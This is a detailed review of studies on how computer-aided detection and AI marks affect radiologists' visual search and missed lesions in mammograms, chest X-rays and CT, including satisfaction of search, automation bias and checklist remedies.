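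The X-rays with neither nodule nor dot also differ between the two experiments, although they look alike in the table. In 2007, readers knew that some X-rays came with a prompt, so the lack of one suggested that the computer had found nothing. If that made them search less carefully, they would have done worse in the baseline condition too, and the loss would not show up in the comparison of 0.68 with 0.65.

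Readers might also search less thoroughly before any marks appear, because they know that a second search with marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility for second-reader displays in mammography in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* No mark is on the screen during the first search, so none could act as a found lesion.

Reliance on the computer is a less natural explanation for the 2007 readers, though. The instructions described each dot as a potential lung nodule, so a missing dot gave no information about a rib or a gallstone. The experiment therefore mostly tests the found-lesion account. The result is compatible with that account but doesn't show that the dot contributed to the loss.

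### From a stricter threshold to a shorter search

The prompted readers were also somewhat more reluctant to report native abnormalities than readers in the earlier experiments (p = 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off). Berbaum and colleagues suggest this stricter threshold may reflect less searching for native abnormalities. But as in the 2015 experiment, we can't tell from ratings alone whether readers searched less or were more cautious.

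The readers may also have differed, because this comparison is between experiments too, and some radiologists report faint shadows more readily than others. The suggestion that readers searched less is reasonable, but to test it, the researchers would have needed to record where readers looked or how long they spent on the rest of the film.

### The same CT scans with marks on and off

The same group came closer to isolating the effect of a mark when it moved from X-rays to CT. *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reversed the usual roles by measuring detection of nodules and adding abnormalities of other kinds. Fifteen residents and fellows read 51 chest CT examinations, 24 of which contained subtle nodules. They read the examinations with and without the added abnormalities, in a mixed order.

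The readers could then return to reread the examinations with other abnormalities, this time with simulated marks pointing at the nodules. The 2007 experiment lacked this comparison between readings with and without marks for the same nodules and other abnormalities.

With the marks, readers were much more accurate on the nodules and no less accurate on the other abnormalities, which had no marks. They even found the other abnormalities sooner. Adamo and colleagues contrast this study with the 2007 experiment, which they cite as evidence that computer marks make no difference to second misses.

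The marks may have saved readers time. Judging a mark is much quicker than searching a stack of CT slices for subtle nodules, so a reader who can leave some of that search to the computer can get to the rest of the chest sooner. A third session fits this explanation. When readers saw only the examinations without other abnormalities, their accuracy on nodules also improved substantially, even without marks. They were able to find more nodules than they did when they had to look for everything, much as the task in the breast mass experiment changed what radiologists noticed. Schartz and colleagues infer that nodule marks may help more in general reading than in experiments where readers search only for nodules.

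The study is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Readers had already read the scans before the session with marks, so practice could have hidden a small drop in detection of the other abnormalities. Every scan in that session also had another abnormality, so readers could have learned to expect one. And if the other abnormalities were fairly obvious, readers would have found them even if the marks were distracting.

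The study also found no satisfaction of search effect without the marks. The other abnormalities did not lower accuracy on the nodules, which Schartz and colleagues suggest may be because readers were already so poor at finding nodules that there was little room for a further drop. That result concerns the effect of other abnormalities on the detection of nodules, whereas any harm from marks on nodules would be to the detection of other abnormalities. The study therefore shows that marks on one kind of lesion need not impair the search for other kinds, but not that the marks prevented a satisfaction of search effect.

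### Marks in displays with at most one target

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found that computer marks had a clear drawback in a laboratory search. They tracked the eyes of untrained people as they looked for a target hidden among distractors in cloudy visual noise. Each display had at most one target. Some people searched with simulated software that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, while others searched without marks.

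The people with marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than the people without marks missed equivalent targets. Search time did not change.

Satisfaction of search can't explain this loss. If the only target in a display is unmarked, any marks are on distractors, so there is no other target to find first. The experiment supplies the missing row of the table, a mark on something harmless, but it used an artificial display and people who had never read an X-ray.

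A person could still mistake a marked distractor for the target. In a display with at most one target, that mistake would give them good reason to stop looking, just as finding the real target would. But the people with marks didn't finish sooner, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

### A fixed amount of time

Drew's group explains the loss by supposing that people give each display a roughly fixed amount of time, so time spent checking marks leaves less for the rest of the display. Someone who allows ten seconds and uses three to check two false marks has only seven left to find an unmarked target. The total is still ten seconds, so measuring it would not reveal the shortened search, just as equal reading times did not reveal one in the forest experiment.

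Unlike the found-lesion and reliance accounts, this account predicts that a mark does harm even if the reader rejects it and doesn't trust the software at all. It also predicts that false marks do as much damage as true ones if they take as long to judge, and that a reader can undo the damage by spending longer.

How much search time the marks would have to take up to explain a drop in detection depends on how people search. Suppose, for illustration, that marks cut the detection of unmarked targets from 80% to 60%. If people searched in perfect order and never went back, the number of targets they found would rise in proportion to search time, so the marks would have to take up a quarter of it. Real searchers do go back, and the later part of a search finds fewer targets, so the marks would have to take up more. If people searched completely at random, the marks would have to take up more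 than 40% of the time. Checking marks is unlikely to take that long unless each display has several of them or the false ones are hard to dismiss.

Reliance on the marks could also contribute to the loss. If half of the displays contain a target, the chance that a display with no marks contains one is only about 22%, because the software marks most targets. People who noticed this had a good reason to search unmarked displays less carefully. Drew and colleagues also suggest that marks can give people a sense of certainty that leads to an incomplete search.

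Displays with an unmarked target and no false marks would help distinguish the two explanations. People have nothing to check in these displays, so the fixed-time account predicts that they will miss no more targets than they do without the software. If they miss more, they are probably relying on the software.

### When the target is easy to find

In a second experiment, Drew's group made the targets easy to find but hard to identify. This time, people with marks were not measurably worse at detecting unmarked targets.

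The fixed-time account explains this well. When every candidate is visible at once, people need little time to find them all, so losing a few seconds to the marks does no harm. In radiology, the account suggests that a reader who loses time to marks should miss more faint nodules, which take searching, but not more large, obvious shadows, where the only difficulty is deciding whether they are cancer.

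The result also counts against one form of reliance, in which a person who trusts the software during an identification task takes a missing mark as a reason to reject a doubtful item. Such reliance should have produced extra misses. But the marks brought no benefit in this experiment either, so people may have ignored them once they could see all the candidates. A radiologist who trusts the software more might behave differently.

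The three experiments also differ in what the computer left unmarked. In the X-ray and CT experiments, the unmarked abnormalities were mostly of other kinds, and neither experiment showed that marks made readers miss more of them. In Drew's first experiment, the unmarked targets were just like the marked ones, and people missed more of them with marks than without. Reliance on the marks would produce this pattern, but the pattern is far from proving reliance, because the experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the searchers' training and the number of false marks.

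### Small differences in coverage

If checking marks takes time away from the rest of the display, people with marks should also look at less of the display. They did in both of Drew's experiments, but the differences were small, and their size depended on how much people were assumed to take in around each point of gaze.

An invented example shows how strongly this assumption can matter. Take a display 20 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, and suppose that people without marks make 30 fixations at random places, while people with marks make only 20 outside the marked spots. Ignoring the edges, the expected coverage is:

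| Assumed radius around each fixation | 30 fixations | 20 fixations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 21% | 15% |
| 2.5 degrees | 77% | 63% |
| 5 degrees | 99.7% | 98% |

Every row uses the same eye movements, with one group making a third fewer fixations than the other, but the gap in coverage is about 6 points with the smallest circle, 14 with the middle one and less than 2 with the largest. A large circle hides the difference because it makes both groups seem to have seen nearly everything.

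If people find a fixed share of the targets within the area they cover, a small gap in coverage can explain only a small loss of targets. For detection to fall from 80% to 60%, coverage would have to fall by a quarter, say from 88% to 66%. If the loss is larger than the gap in coverage can explain, either the useful field of view is narrower than the circles, or many of the missed targets lie close to where people looked. In the second case, lower coverage explains only part of the loss, and people may also have moved on too quickly to recognise the target, or noticed something doubtful and dismissed it.

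Coverage also fell in the second experiment, but detection of unmarked targets did not measurably decline. Looking at less of a display does no harm if a person can spot the target farther from where they are looking.

### Marks on mammograms, and rarer targets

Marks can also cause errors in mammograms, not only in artificial noise. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked people to look for masses in mammograms and found that correct marks reduced misses, but people were more likely to misidentify a mass outside the mark. They also studied rare targets, which people normally miss more often than common ones. With marks, and when people had to search for a range of targets, this difference did not appear.

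Rarity may still matter for the unmarked targets. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used eye tracking to examine the harm from marks when targets are rare, as cancers are in screening. They note that screening programmes use computer-aided detection on mammograms from millions of women a year, although several large studies have found no benefit for breast cancer detection.

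Losses on unmarked lesions could help explain such a result, because they offset gains on marked ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers find 80% of cancers without software. With software that marks 75% of cancers, their detection of the unmarked ones falls to 60%. They would then have to find about 87% of the marked cancers to detect as many in total as before.

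## Eye-tracked reading of mammograms and chest X-rays with AI

Since 2025, several groups have tracked radiologists' eyes while they read mammograms or chest X-rays with current AI software, or with boxes that imitate its marks. These experiments can help decide between the found-lesion and reliance accounts only if some lesions are unmarked. The clearest test is a lesion on an image with no marks at all, because nothing there can act as a found lesion.

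### A narrower search that found more cancers

Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), describes two experiments with Transpara, a commercial AI system for mammograms. One appeared in 2025 as *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. In it, twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. They read them all without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. In the AI session, they saw the software's overall risk category (low, intermediate, medium-high or very high) as soon as they opened a case, but its marks appeared only when they clicked a button.

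With AI, the average ROC area rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was significant by itself. The average reading took about 30 seconds in both sessions, but the radiologists divided that time differently. They spent 5.4 seconds looking at the regions around cancers, up from 4.4, and their coverage of the breast fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. (Both coverage figures are low, probably because the radiologists viewed four images at once on a large screen.)

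A narrower search can help because most of a mammogram is normal tissue. A radiologist who spends less time on that tissue and looks again at a doubtful marked region may recognise a cancer they would otherwise have missed. But a cancer that the software did not mark lies in the tissue that now gets less attention.

Whether readers find more cancers overall then depends mostly on how many the software marks. Suppose it marks 95 out of 100, and readers' detection of those rises by six percentage points, a gain of nearly six cancers. Even if readers used to find four of the five unmarked cancers and now find none, they still find more cancers overall. If the software marks only 70 out of 100, the same six-point improvement adds about four cancers, and a 14-point drop in detection of the other 30 would cancel that gain.

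On its own, the software in the 2025 experiment had an ROC area of 0.99 on these images, and it did not put any of the 75 mammograms with cancer in the low-risk category, so the radiologists had few unmarked cancers to miss, if any. In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers argues that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because such software performs as well as radiologists. That is a fair point about screening as a whole, but the experiment can't show how much worse radiologists do on the cancers the software misses.

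Twelve of the women had two or three lesions, but the scoring did not test whether an AI mark on one lesion makes readers miss another. A radiologist who recalled a woman because of one lesion got full credit, even if they missed the others. The radiologists could also mark only one suspicious spot in each view, and Gommers acknowledges that this may have caused satisfaction of search in both sessions.

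### What kinds of error remained

Gommers and colleagues classified every missed cancer by gaze, counting a fixation within 3 degrees of the lesion's edge as a look and setting the boundary between recognition and decision errors at one second. The shares of the three error types did not change significantly, but the total number of misses fell, so it helps to convert the shares into approximate counts.

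| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, out of 900 readings | 165 | 115 |
| Search errors | about 21 (12.7%) | about 10 (8.7%) |
| Recognition errors | about 50 (30.1%) | about 24 (20.5%) |
| Decision errors | about 94 (57.2%) | about 81 (70.8%) |

Search and recognition errors roughly halved, while decision errors fell by only about a seventh. This makes sense if the marks mainly helped radiologists find and notice lesions, and left them to decide whether the lesions were cancer. But a mark can keep a reader looking at a lesion for more than a second even if the reader doesn't recognise it, and the one-second rule would then count the miss as a decision error. Marks therefore make dwell time, already a doubtful guide to what a reader is thinking, less reliable.

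Search errors did not rise, as they should have if marks had made radiologists overlook other parts of the breast. But the set had so few unmarked cancers that these errors could not have risen much.

Four of the 12 radiologists detected fewer cancers with AI. These four also had the lowest coverage in the AI session, between 5.6% and 6.4% of the breast. However, they had the largest improvements in specificity, and the ROC area rose for each of them. A stricter decision threshold therefore explains their missed cancers better than a failure to look. This pattern was found after the fact in only four readers, but it shows why coverage needs to be interpreted alongside false alarms.

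### Faster reading after a reassuring score

Reading times are clearer evidence that the radiologists relied on the AI. With it, they spent 20.1 seconds on low-risk mammograms, down from 25.1, and 47.2 seconds on medium-high-risk ones, up from 36.7. Practice could have made them faster the second time, but it would not have slowed them down on the more suspicious cases.

The low-risk mammograms apparently had no marks, so the radiologists can't have sped up because they treated a mark as a found lesion. The low score itself is the likely reason, and RSNA quotes Gommers saying that low scores probably reassured the readers. That reassurance was justified here, since none of the women had cancer. The radiologists also recalled fewer of these women, and specificity rose from 93.8% to 98.2%.

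A moderately low score may also wrongly reassure a reader. The software rated four of the cancers as intermediate risk. Radiologists recalled these women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. One was a 50-year-old with an ill-defined mass. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and four did with it. A difference of three readings proves nothing by itself, but it suggests that relying on the software could do harm even when it marks the lesion, if it gives the lesion a low score.

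Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, points out in an editorial that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he concludes that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation." That is correct for these images, because a reader who copied the software would have beaten the average radiologist. On a set of images that the software gets wrong, readers would do better by relying on it less.

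### When the software missed the cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a set with many such images. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, another commercial system. Lunit had correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, and put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

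On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This drop of 32 percentage points is far larger than the drop of 6 or 7 points in the added-nodule experiments. The readers' sensitivity without AI also shows that people don't necessarily miss the same cancers as the software.

To test the two accounts, we would need to know whether the AI marked other areas of these 14 mammograms or marked nothing, which isn't in the abstract. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as writing that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which could describe either case. It's quite possible that the AI marked other areas, because it marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram from the experiment with three marks.

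If all 14 mammograms had no marks, the found-lesion account can't explain the loss. If most had marks elsewhere, attention to those marks could have contributed. The result fits the reliance account in both cases, because the readers might have relied on the absence of a mark at the cancer.

### How much a stricter threshold could explain

Readers also recalled fewer women without cancer. On the 14 normal mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false alarms fell from 79% to 61%. If the readers had simply followed the marks, the false marks should have produced more false alarms.

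The scores may explain it. On the normal mammogram that AuntMinnie shows, two marks had scores of 35% and the third had 10%. Six of the ten readers reported a suspicious area without AI, and two did with it. Some readers may well have dismissed a region that already looked doubtful because they saw that its score was 10%.

By a rough calculation, a stricter threshold could account for about 20 of the 32 points of lost sensitivity, leaving 12 to explain. The calculation assumes that the readers' levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the missed cancers and one for the falsely marked normal mammograms. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 79% to 61% would then also cut detection of the cancers from 71% to about 51%.

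The calculation treats group medians as if they came from one reader, and it assumes that the threshold rose equally for both kinds of image. The second assumption is doubtful because a reader who relies on the software should become stricter mainly about areas without a mark. The remaining 12 points could therefore also come from a stricter threshold. The right comparison would be with normal mammograms that had no marks, but the set had only six.

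Another possible explanation is that the AI session always came second. Readers may recall fewer women the second time they read a set, with or without AI. Randomly assigning half the readers to start with the AI session would have separated the two effects.

### What the small change in fixations means

On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, down from 0.47 without. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the lost sensitivity to this drop and writes that "the visual search itself contracted."

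The drop in fixation rate, about 6%, looks too small to explain the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. If detection fell in proportion to the number of fixations and readers spent the same time on each case, sensitivity would have fallen only to about 66%. The rate is also hard to interpret. People make about four eye movements a second, so a rate below one fixation every two seconds must leave out most fixations, perhaps because it counts only gaze held on particular areas.

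A fixation rate also does not show where the readers looked. Whether they made slightly fewer fixations or just as many, they could have looked at every cancer they missed or at none of them. Sorting the misses into search, recognition and decision errors would show which happened, but the abstract does not report that breakdown.

Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI in one group of cases, lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The abstract and Hall give this result for normal mammograms with false marks, but AuntMinnie gives it for the missed cancers. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds per fixation can't explain much.

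One result does suggest that the software affected gaze. According to a passage that Hall quotes, fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. If readers had simply looked around less the second time, their fixations should also have changed on the 26 correctly marked cancers. But they may have looked around less on all the images, with correct marks attracting enough extra gaze to hide the decrease.

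### Cancers on images with no marks at all

The other experiment in Gommers's thesis comes closest to testing the two accounts. Nine Dutch screening radiologists each read a different set of 150 mammograms three times, at least 18 days apart. They read once without AI, once with the risk category shown immediately and the marks on request, and once with both shown immediately. Each radiologist did the three sessions in random order.

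Gommers and colleagues deliberately included many mammograms that the software got wrong. The version they used put a mammogram in the low-risk category and showed no marks when every region scored below 43. A cancer that scored below 43 was therefore on an image with no marks.

Gommers reports percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them. In each session, the nine cancers without marks were read 81 times in total, and the 36 normal mammograms without marks 324 times.

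| Women recalled, on mammograms with no marks | Without AI | Marks on request | Marks shown immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | 22 of 81 (27.2%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) | 10 of 81 (12.3%) |
| Without cancer | 38 of 324 (11.7%) | 18 of 324 (5.6%) | 18 of 324 (5.6%) |

Radiologists detected fewer of these cancers even though the images had no mark that could act as a found lesion. The reliance account predicts this drop, but the found-lesion account does not. Radiologists also recalled half as many women without cancer, so those who saw a low-risk label evidently wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. This looks like a Type II effect, the stricter threshold that Berbaum's group found when an X-ray had an added nodule, but here the low-risk label seems to have caused it.

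On the 39 normal mammograms with false marks, the radiologists recalled slightly more women with AI than without it, about 43% compared with 40%, so they did not become stricter about everything. Their threshold for recall seems to have depended on the software's output for each image. The random order also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that readers recall fewer women the second time they see a set.

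Nine cancers is a small sample, though, and neither drop in sensitivity was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.29 with marks on request and 0.03 with marks shown immediately, against a cut-off of about 0.017). Stronger evidence comes from all 48 mammograms that the software got wrong, where the ROC area fell significantly in both cases, from 0.383 without AI to 0.230 and 0.213 with it. The area was below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, even without AI because the researchers had selected cancers that the software rated as harmless and normal images that it rated as suspicious, and radiologists often made the same mistakes. The further drop means that AI moved their ratings closer to the software's. Higher ratings of falsely marked normal images could have contributed to this drop, so it doesn't isolate the effect on unmarked cancers.

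These mammograms had no marks to show, so the table is not evidence that showing marks immediately does more harm than showing them on request. The radiologists saw the same low-risk label immediately in both AI sessions, and the sessions differed only in whether they had to click a button to learn that nothing was marked. The difference between 16 and 10 recalls is more likely to be due to chance (p = 0.058).

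The label also limits the result because it states outright that the software rated the image low-risk, while many systems only leave such images unmarked. Readers may react less strongly to an unmarked image, but none of the sessions tested this.

The experiment also shows that an average can easily hide a loss on unmarked cancers. When the software showed everything immediately, the radiologists recalled women with unmarked cancers in 12 fewer readings than without AI, and they recalled women with marked cancers in seven more. Over all 75 cancers, sensitivity barely changed, from 73.3% to 72.6%.

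The researchers recorded the radiologists' gaze in this experiment but have not yet analysed it. If the radiologists never looked at the nine unmarked cancers in the AI sessions, the low-risk label shortened their search. If they looked at them for as long as they did without AI, the label changed their judgement of what they saw. False alarms halved, which fits a change of judgement, but a shorter search could also reduce both detections and false alarms, as in Berbaum's 2015 experiment.

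### No box or a wrong box on a chest X-ray

An experiment with chest X-rays separated images with no marks from images with a box marking the wrong place. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists, with 11 years, five years and one year of experience, to read 180 chest X-rays, two thirds of which had a single lung nodule or mass. The experiment used no AI. The correct boxes came from lesion annotations supplied with the images, and a radiologist placed the wrong ones by hand, but the researchers told the readers that all the boxes came from AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

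Of the 120 lesions, 96 had a correct box, 12 were on X-rays with no box, and 12 were on X-rays with a box in the wrong place, such as around a nipple shadow or two overlapping ribs. The radiologists read every X-ray with the boxes on and then, at least two weeks later, with the boxes off. This allows a comparison close to the three-way one described at the start of this report.

Matsumoto and colleagues do not list detection for the wrong-box group separately, but it follows by subtraction. With the boxes on, for example, the radiologist with five years' experience reported 97 of the 120 lesions. These included 95 with a correct box and two with no box, which leaves none of the 12 lesions with a wrong box elsewhere. Doing the same for each radiologist and session gives these derived counts:

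| Lesions reported | Boxes off | Boxes on |
|---|---|---|
| No box anywhere, all three radiologists | 20 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| – radiologist with five years' experience | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| – the other two | 12 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Wrong box elsewhere, all three radiologists | 21 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| – radiologist with five years' experience | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| – the other two | 13 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

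Both losses in the totals, a small one when there is no box and a larger one when there is a wrong box, come from one of the three radiologists. The other two reported slightly more unmarked lesions with the boxes on than with them off. The totals are therefore weak evidence that both accounts are partly right.

The radiologist with five years' experience seems to have largely copied the boxes. On the 48 normal X-rays without a box, this reader made 17 false alarms with the boxes off and one with them on. On the 12 normal X-rays with a wrong box, false alarms rose from five to ten with the boxes on. The reader's sensitivity with the boxes on was 80.8% and specificity 81.7%, almost exactly the figures the researchers had given for the software.

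This is a clear case of reliance. The further drop from two lesions to none when there was a wrong box is too small to be evidence for the found-lesion account, and with only two lesions to start from, this reader could not have shown a larger one.

Copying the software was also risky here. Of the 60 X-rays without a box, 12 (one in five) had a lesion, whereas an unmarked image in the screening example at the start of this report had about a 1 in 900 chance of containing cancer. A radiologist who knows only that the software has 80% sensitivity can't tell how likely an unmarked image is to contain a lesion, because that also depends on how common lesions are.

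The other two radiologists became more willing to report abnormalities when the boxes were on. Their false alarms on normal X-rays without a box rose from three to 13 for one reader and from two to six for the other. This greater willingness could by itself explain why they reported a few more unmarked lesions. They may have taken a missing box less seriously than their colleague did, or they may have been less strict in the first session, when the boxes were always on. With only three readers, the average effect means little, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. A department whose radiologists respond to AI this differently could have a serious problem with one of them that doesn't show in its overall figures.

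### Why coverage fell in one experiment and rose in another

Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for the 96 lesions with a correct AI box. With the boxes on, the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. By contrast, AI lowered coverage in the 2025 mammography experiment.

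A correct box is the kind of mark most like a found lesion, because the reader will usually accept it. If accepting it ended the search, coverage should have fallen. Instead, the radiologists spent more than three extra seconds looking at things other than the lesion. This counts against early stopping, and also against a strict version of the fixed-time account, in which checking marks takes time away from the rest of the image. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, median reading time also rose, from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more, although images with many marks may have more to check.

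Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI on gaze depends on the type of image and the task. That may be true, but the order of the sessions is a simpler explanation. Coverage was lower with AI in the mammography experiment, where radiologists used AI in the second session, and higher with the boxes in the chest X-ray experiment, where they used the boxes in the first. In both experiments, radiologists covered less of the images the second time they read them. People who are used to the equipment and have seen the images before might well look around less, with or without AI.

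The order of the readings could account for much of the change in coverage in both experiments, but neither experiment can show how much. Order can't explain everything, because reading time in the mammography experiment rose for some risk categories and fell for others, which repetition alone would not cause.

The researchers also measured coverage differently in the two experiments. In the mammography experiment, they drew a circle around each fixation. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square along the path of the gaze, including those the eyes crossed while jumping between fixations. People take in very little during these jumps, so a radiologist who kept looking back and forth between a box and another part of the lung would score high coverage without examining most of the tissue in between. With the boxes on, the gaze path was 2,076 pixels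 longer, or nearly half a metre on the screen.

Even a real increase in coverage would be weak evidence about the risk to unmarked lesions. The analysis included only X-rays on which the single lesion had a correct box, so there was no other lesion for a wider search to find. On these X-rays, the radiologist who copied the boxes had higher median coverage with the boxes on (52.9%) than off (46.8%), yet missed 22 of the 24 lesions without a correct box.

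### AI suggestions beside the image

Software can also make suggestions without marking the image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of six radiology residents and two medical students as they read 35 chest X-rays of intensive care patients. In one session, the readers filled in a standard form beside the X-ray, grading findings such as fluid around the lungs. In another, AI had filled in the form, and the readers could change its answers.

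The readers were more accurate with the AI answers, and their average time per X-ray fell from 37 seconds to 25. None of the gaze measures differed significantly between the two forms, though the average number of eye movements over the X-ray fell from 123 to 97. The lack of a significant difference would be expected if marks change gaze mainly by being conspicuous, because the AI answers left the X-ray itself unchanged. But with only eight readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

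On such a form, a wrong answer of "none" from the software is equivalent to an unmarked lesion. A reader who accepts that answer has relied on the software, even if they have looked at the whole X-ray. Gaze measures averaged over all 35 X-rays would not reveal this mistake.

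## Attempts to prevent second misses, from checklists to AI

Textbooks still recommend Tuddenham's remedy of searching every film in a fixed order. One order for chest X-rays starts with the windpipe and the roots of the lungs and finishes with the soft tissues and bones. A fixed order is meant to make readers cover the whole image and therefore overlook less.

### Searching in a fixed order

Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, tested both parts of this reasoning. They divided chest X-rays into 49 squares and recorded which squares students, residents and radiologists looked at and in what order. The radiologists kept to a more consistent order than the students, but they looked at fewer of the squares (50%, compared with 63%) and finished in less than half the time. They also tended to be more accurate, but this analysis used only normal X-rays, so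 accuracy meant avoiding false alarms.

In a second experiment, which included X-rays with abnormalities, 75 medical students watched a training video and practised on five images. One group learned to search in a fixed order, another to cover the whole image in any order, and a third to look at whatever caught their attention. The fixed-order group did no better on the test than the group who followed their attention, and the full-coverage group did worse than both. Students who searched more systematically covered more of the image (a correlation of 0.35), but coverage was not significantly correlated with performance (0.13).

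The participants were beginners with about half an hour of instruction, and the experiment did not measure second misses separately. The result still undermines the reasoning behind Tuddenham's remedy, because covering more of the image did not improve detection. Radiologists may also find a fixed order hard to follow. Kok and colleagues note that most radiologists say they use one, but earlier eye-tracking studies had not found it in their eye movements.

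### Checklists, written and spoken

Berbaum's group got the idea for checklists by accident, when talking aloud seemed to protect readers from satisfaction of search in their 2000 experiment. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, 20 radiologists used a written checklist to read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, the list began with an overall impression and then the lungs, the order readers had used most often in the 2000 experiment.

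When readers used the checklist, the nodule had no measurable effect on their accuracy for native abnormalities. But their ROC area averaged only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for readers who had talked through the same X-rays. Berbaum's group concluded that the results did not justify recommending a checklist.

A remedy can appear to abolish satisfaction of search if it makes readers less accurate on X-rays without a nodule, because their accuracy then has less room to fall when a nodule is present. It isn't clear that the checklist did this, because it was compared with talking, not with ordinary reading. In the 2007 experiment with computer prompts, readers who used neither remedy also scored 0.68 on X-rays without the nodule. If the two sets of X-rays were equally difficult, the checklist did little harm and the difference came from talking.

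The written checklist may also have left readers more reluctant to report a second abnormality, which a comparison of ROC areas would not reveal.

Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. AuntMinnie reports that those who would consider using one had a lower ROC area than the others (0.64 versus 0.71) and a larger satisfaction of search effect. Perhaps less accurate readers feel more need for a checklist.

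Readers had to turn away from the X-ray to consult the list, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) tested a spoken checklist in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. Twenty radiologists used it while reading 64 chest X-rays, again with and without a nodule. The nodule still made them substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that the spoken checklist did not reduce this effect, though it could help readers, especially students, organise their search and reports.

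Talking freely may have worked better because it let readers follow their own search strategy, as the 2006 paper suggests. But the evidence for talking was about accuracy, whereas the spoken checklist failed because readers' decision thresholds became stricter, which might also have happened to readers who talked freely.

### When the reader has already looked

A checklist can prompt a radiologist to look at the heart, but this helps little if they have already looked there. In Berbaum's 1998 experiment, search errors, in which the reader never looked at the lesion, made up only about 7% of all errors. A perfect scanning routine could have prevented at most those errors, and fewer if readers failed to recognise some of the lesions it led them to look at.

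Scanning the image more thoroughly also does little to correct a stricter threshold for reporting, because the radiologist may have already noticed a faint shadow but not want to report it. Encouraging readers to report more doubtful shadows would recover some lesions but also cause more false alarms.

Scanning routines can help more if readers shorten their search after finding something, as the volunteers in the forest experiment did. They also suit abdominal films taken with contrast, on which radiologists missed abnormalities mainly because they hadn't looked in the right places. One way to make them look is to have them report on the rest of the abdomen before the organ that holds the contrast, since having to describe the gallbladder, for example, gives them a reason to examine it.

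Changing the reporting order should help less on chest X-rays, because readers had usually looked at the abnormality they missed. It might still help if judging an obvious nodule first makes readers stricter about everything else. The response sheet in the 2007 experiment listed the prompted nodule first, and no version listed it last, so the experiment can't show whether the order contributed to the loss of accuracy.

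### Did AI offset satisfaction of search in the liver?

Unlike a checklist, AI marks can point to a particular lesion. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, studied these marks using CT scans from 277 patients with colorectal cancer. The scans showed 989 liver lesions, of which 324 were metastases (cancer that had spread from the bowel) and most of the rest were harmless cysts. The software's maker funded the study.

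Six radiologists read the scans in four sessions, doing each of two tasks once without AI and once with marked images available from the start. In one task, they reported every liver lesion and rated how likely it was to be a metastasis. In the other, they reported only suspected metastases. The percentages of benign lesions in the table follow from the published specificity.

| Task | Metastases identified | Benign lesions judged to be metastases | Median reading time |
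|---|---|---|---|
| Report every lesion, without AI | 68.0% | 17.2% | 38 seconds |
| Report every lesion, with AI | 67.8% | 16.1% | 30 seconds |
| Report only suspected metastases, without AI | 62.5% | 10.2% | 18 seconds |
| Report only suspected metastases, with AI | 66.8% | 10.4% | 17 seconds |

AI improved sensitivity only in the task where radiologists reported only suspected metastases. Yoon and colleagues suggest that satisfaction of search had lowered sensitivity in this task, and that the AI marks helped by pointing out metastases that radiologists would otherwise overlook after finding an obvious one.

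The experiment did not test that explanation. It varied the task and the AI, but a test of satisfaction of search has to vary whether another lesion is present. A mark can also help a reader find the only metastasis in a liver, when no earlier finding could have caused a miss.

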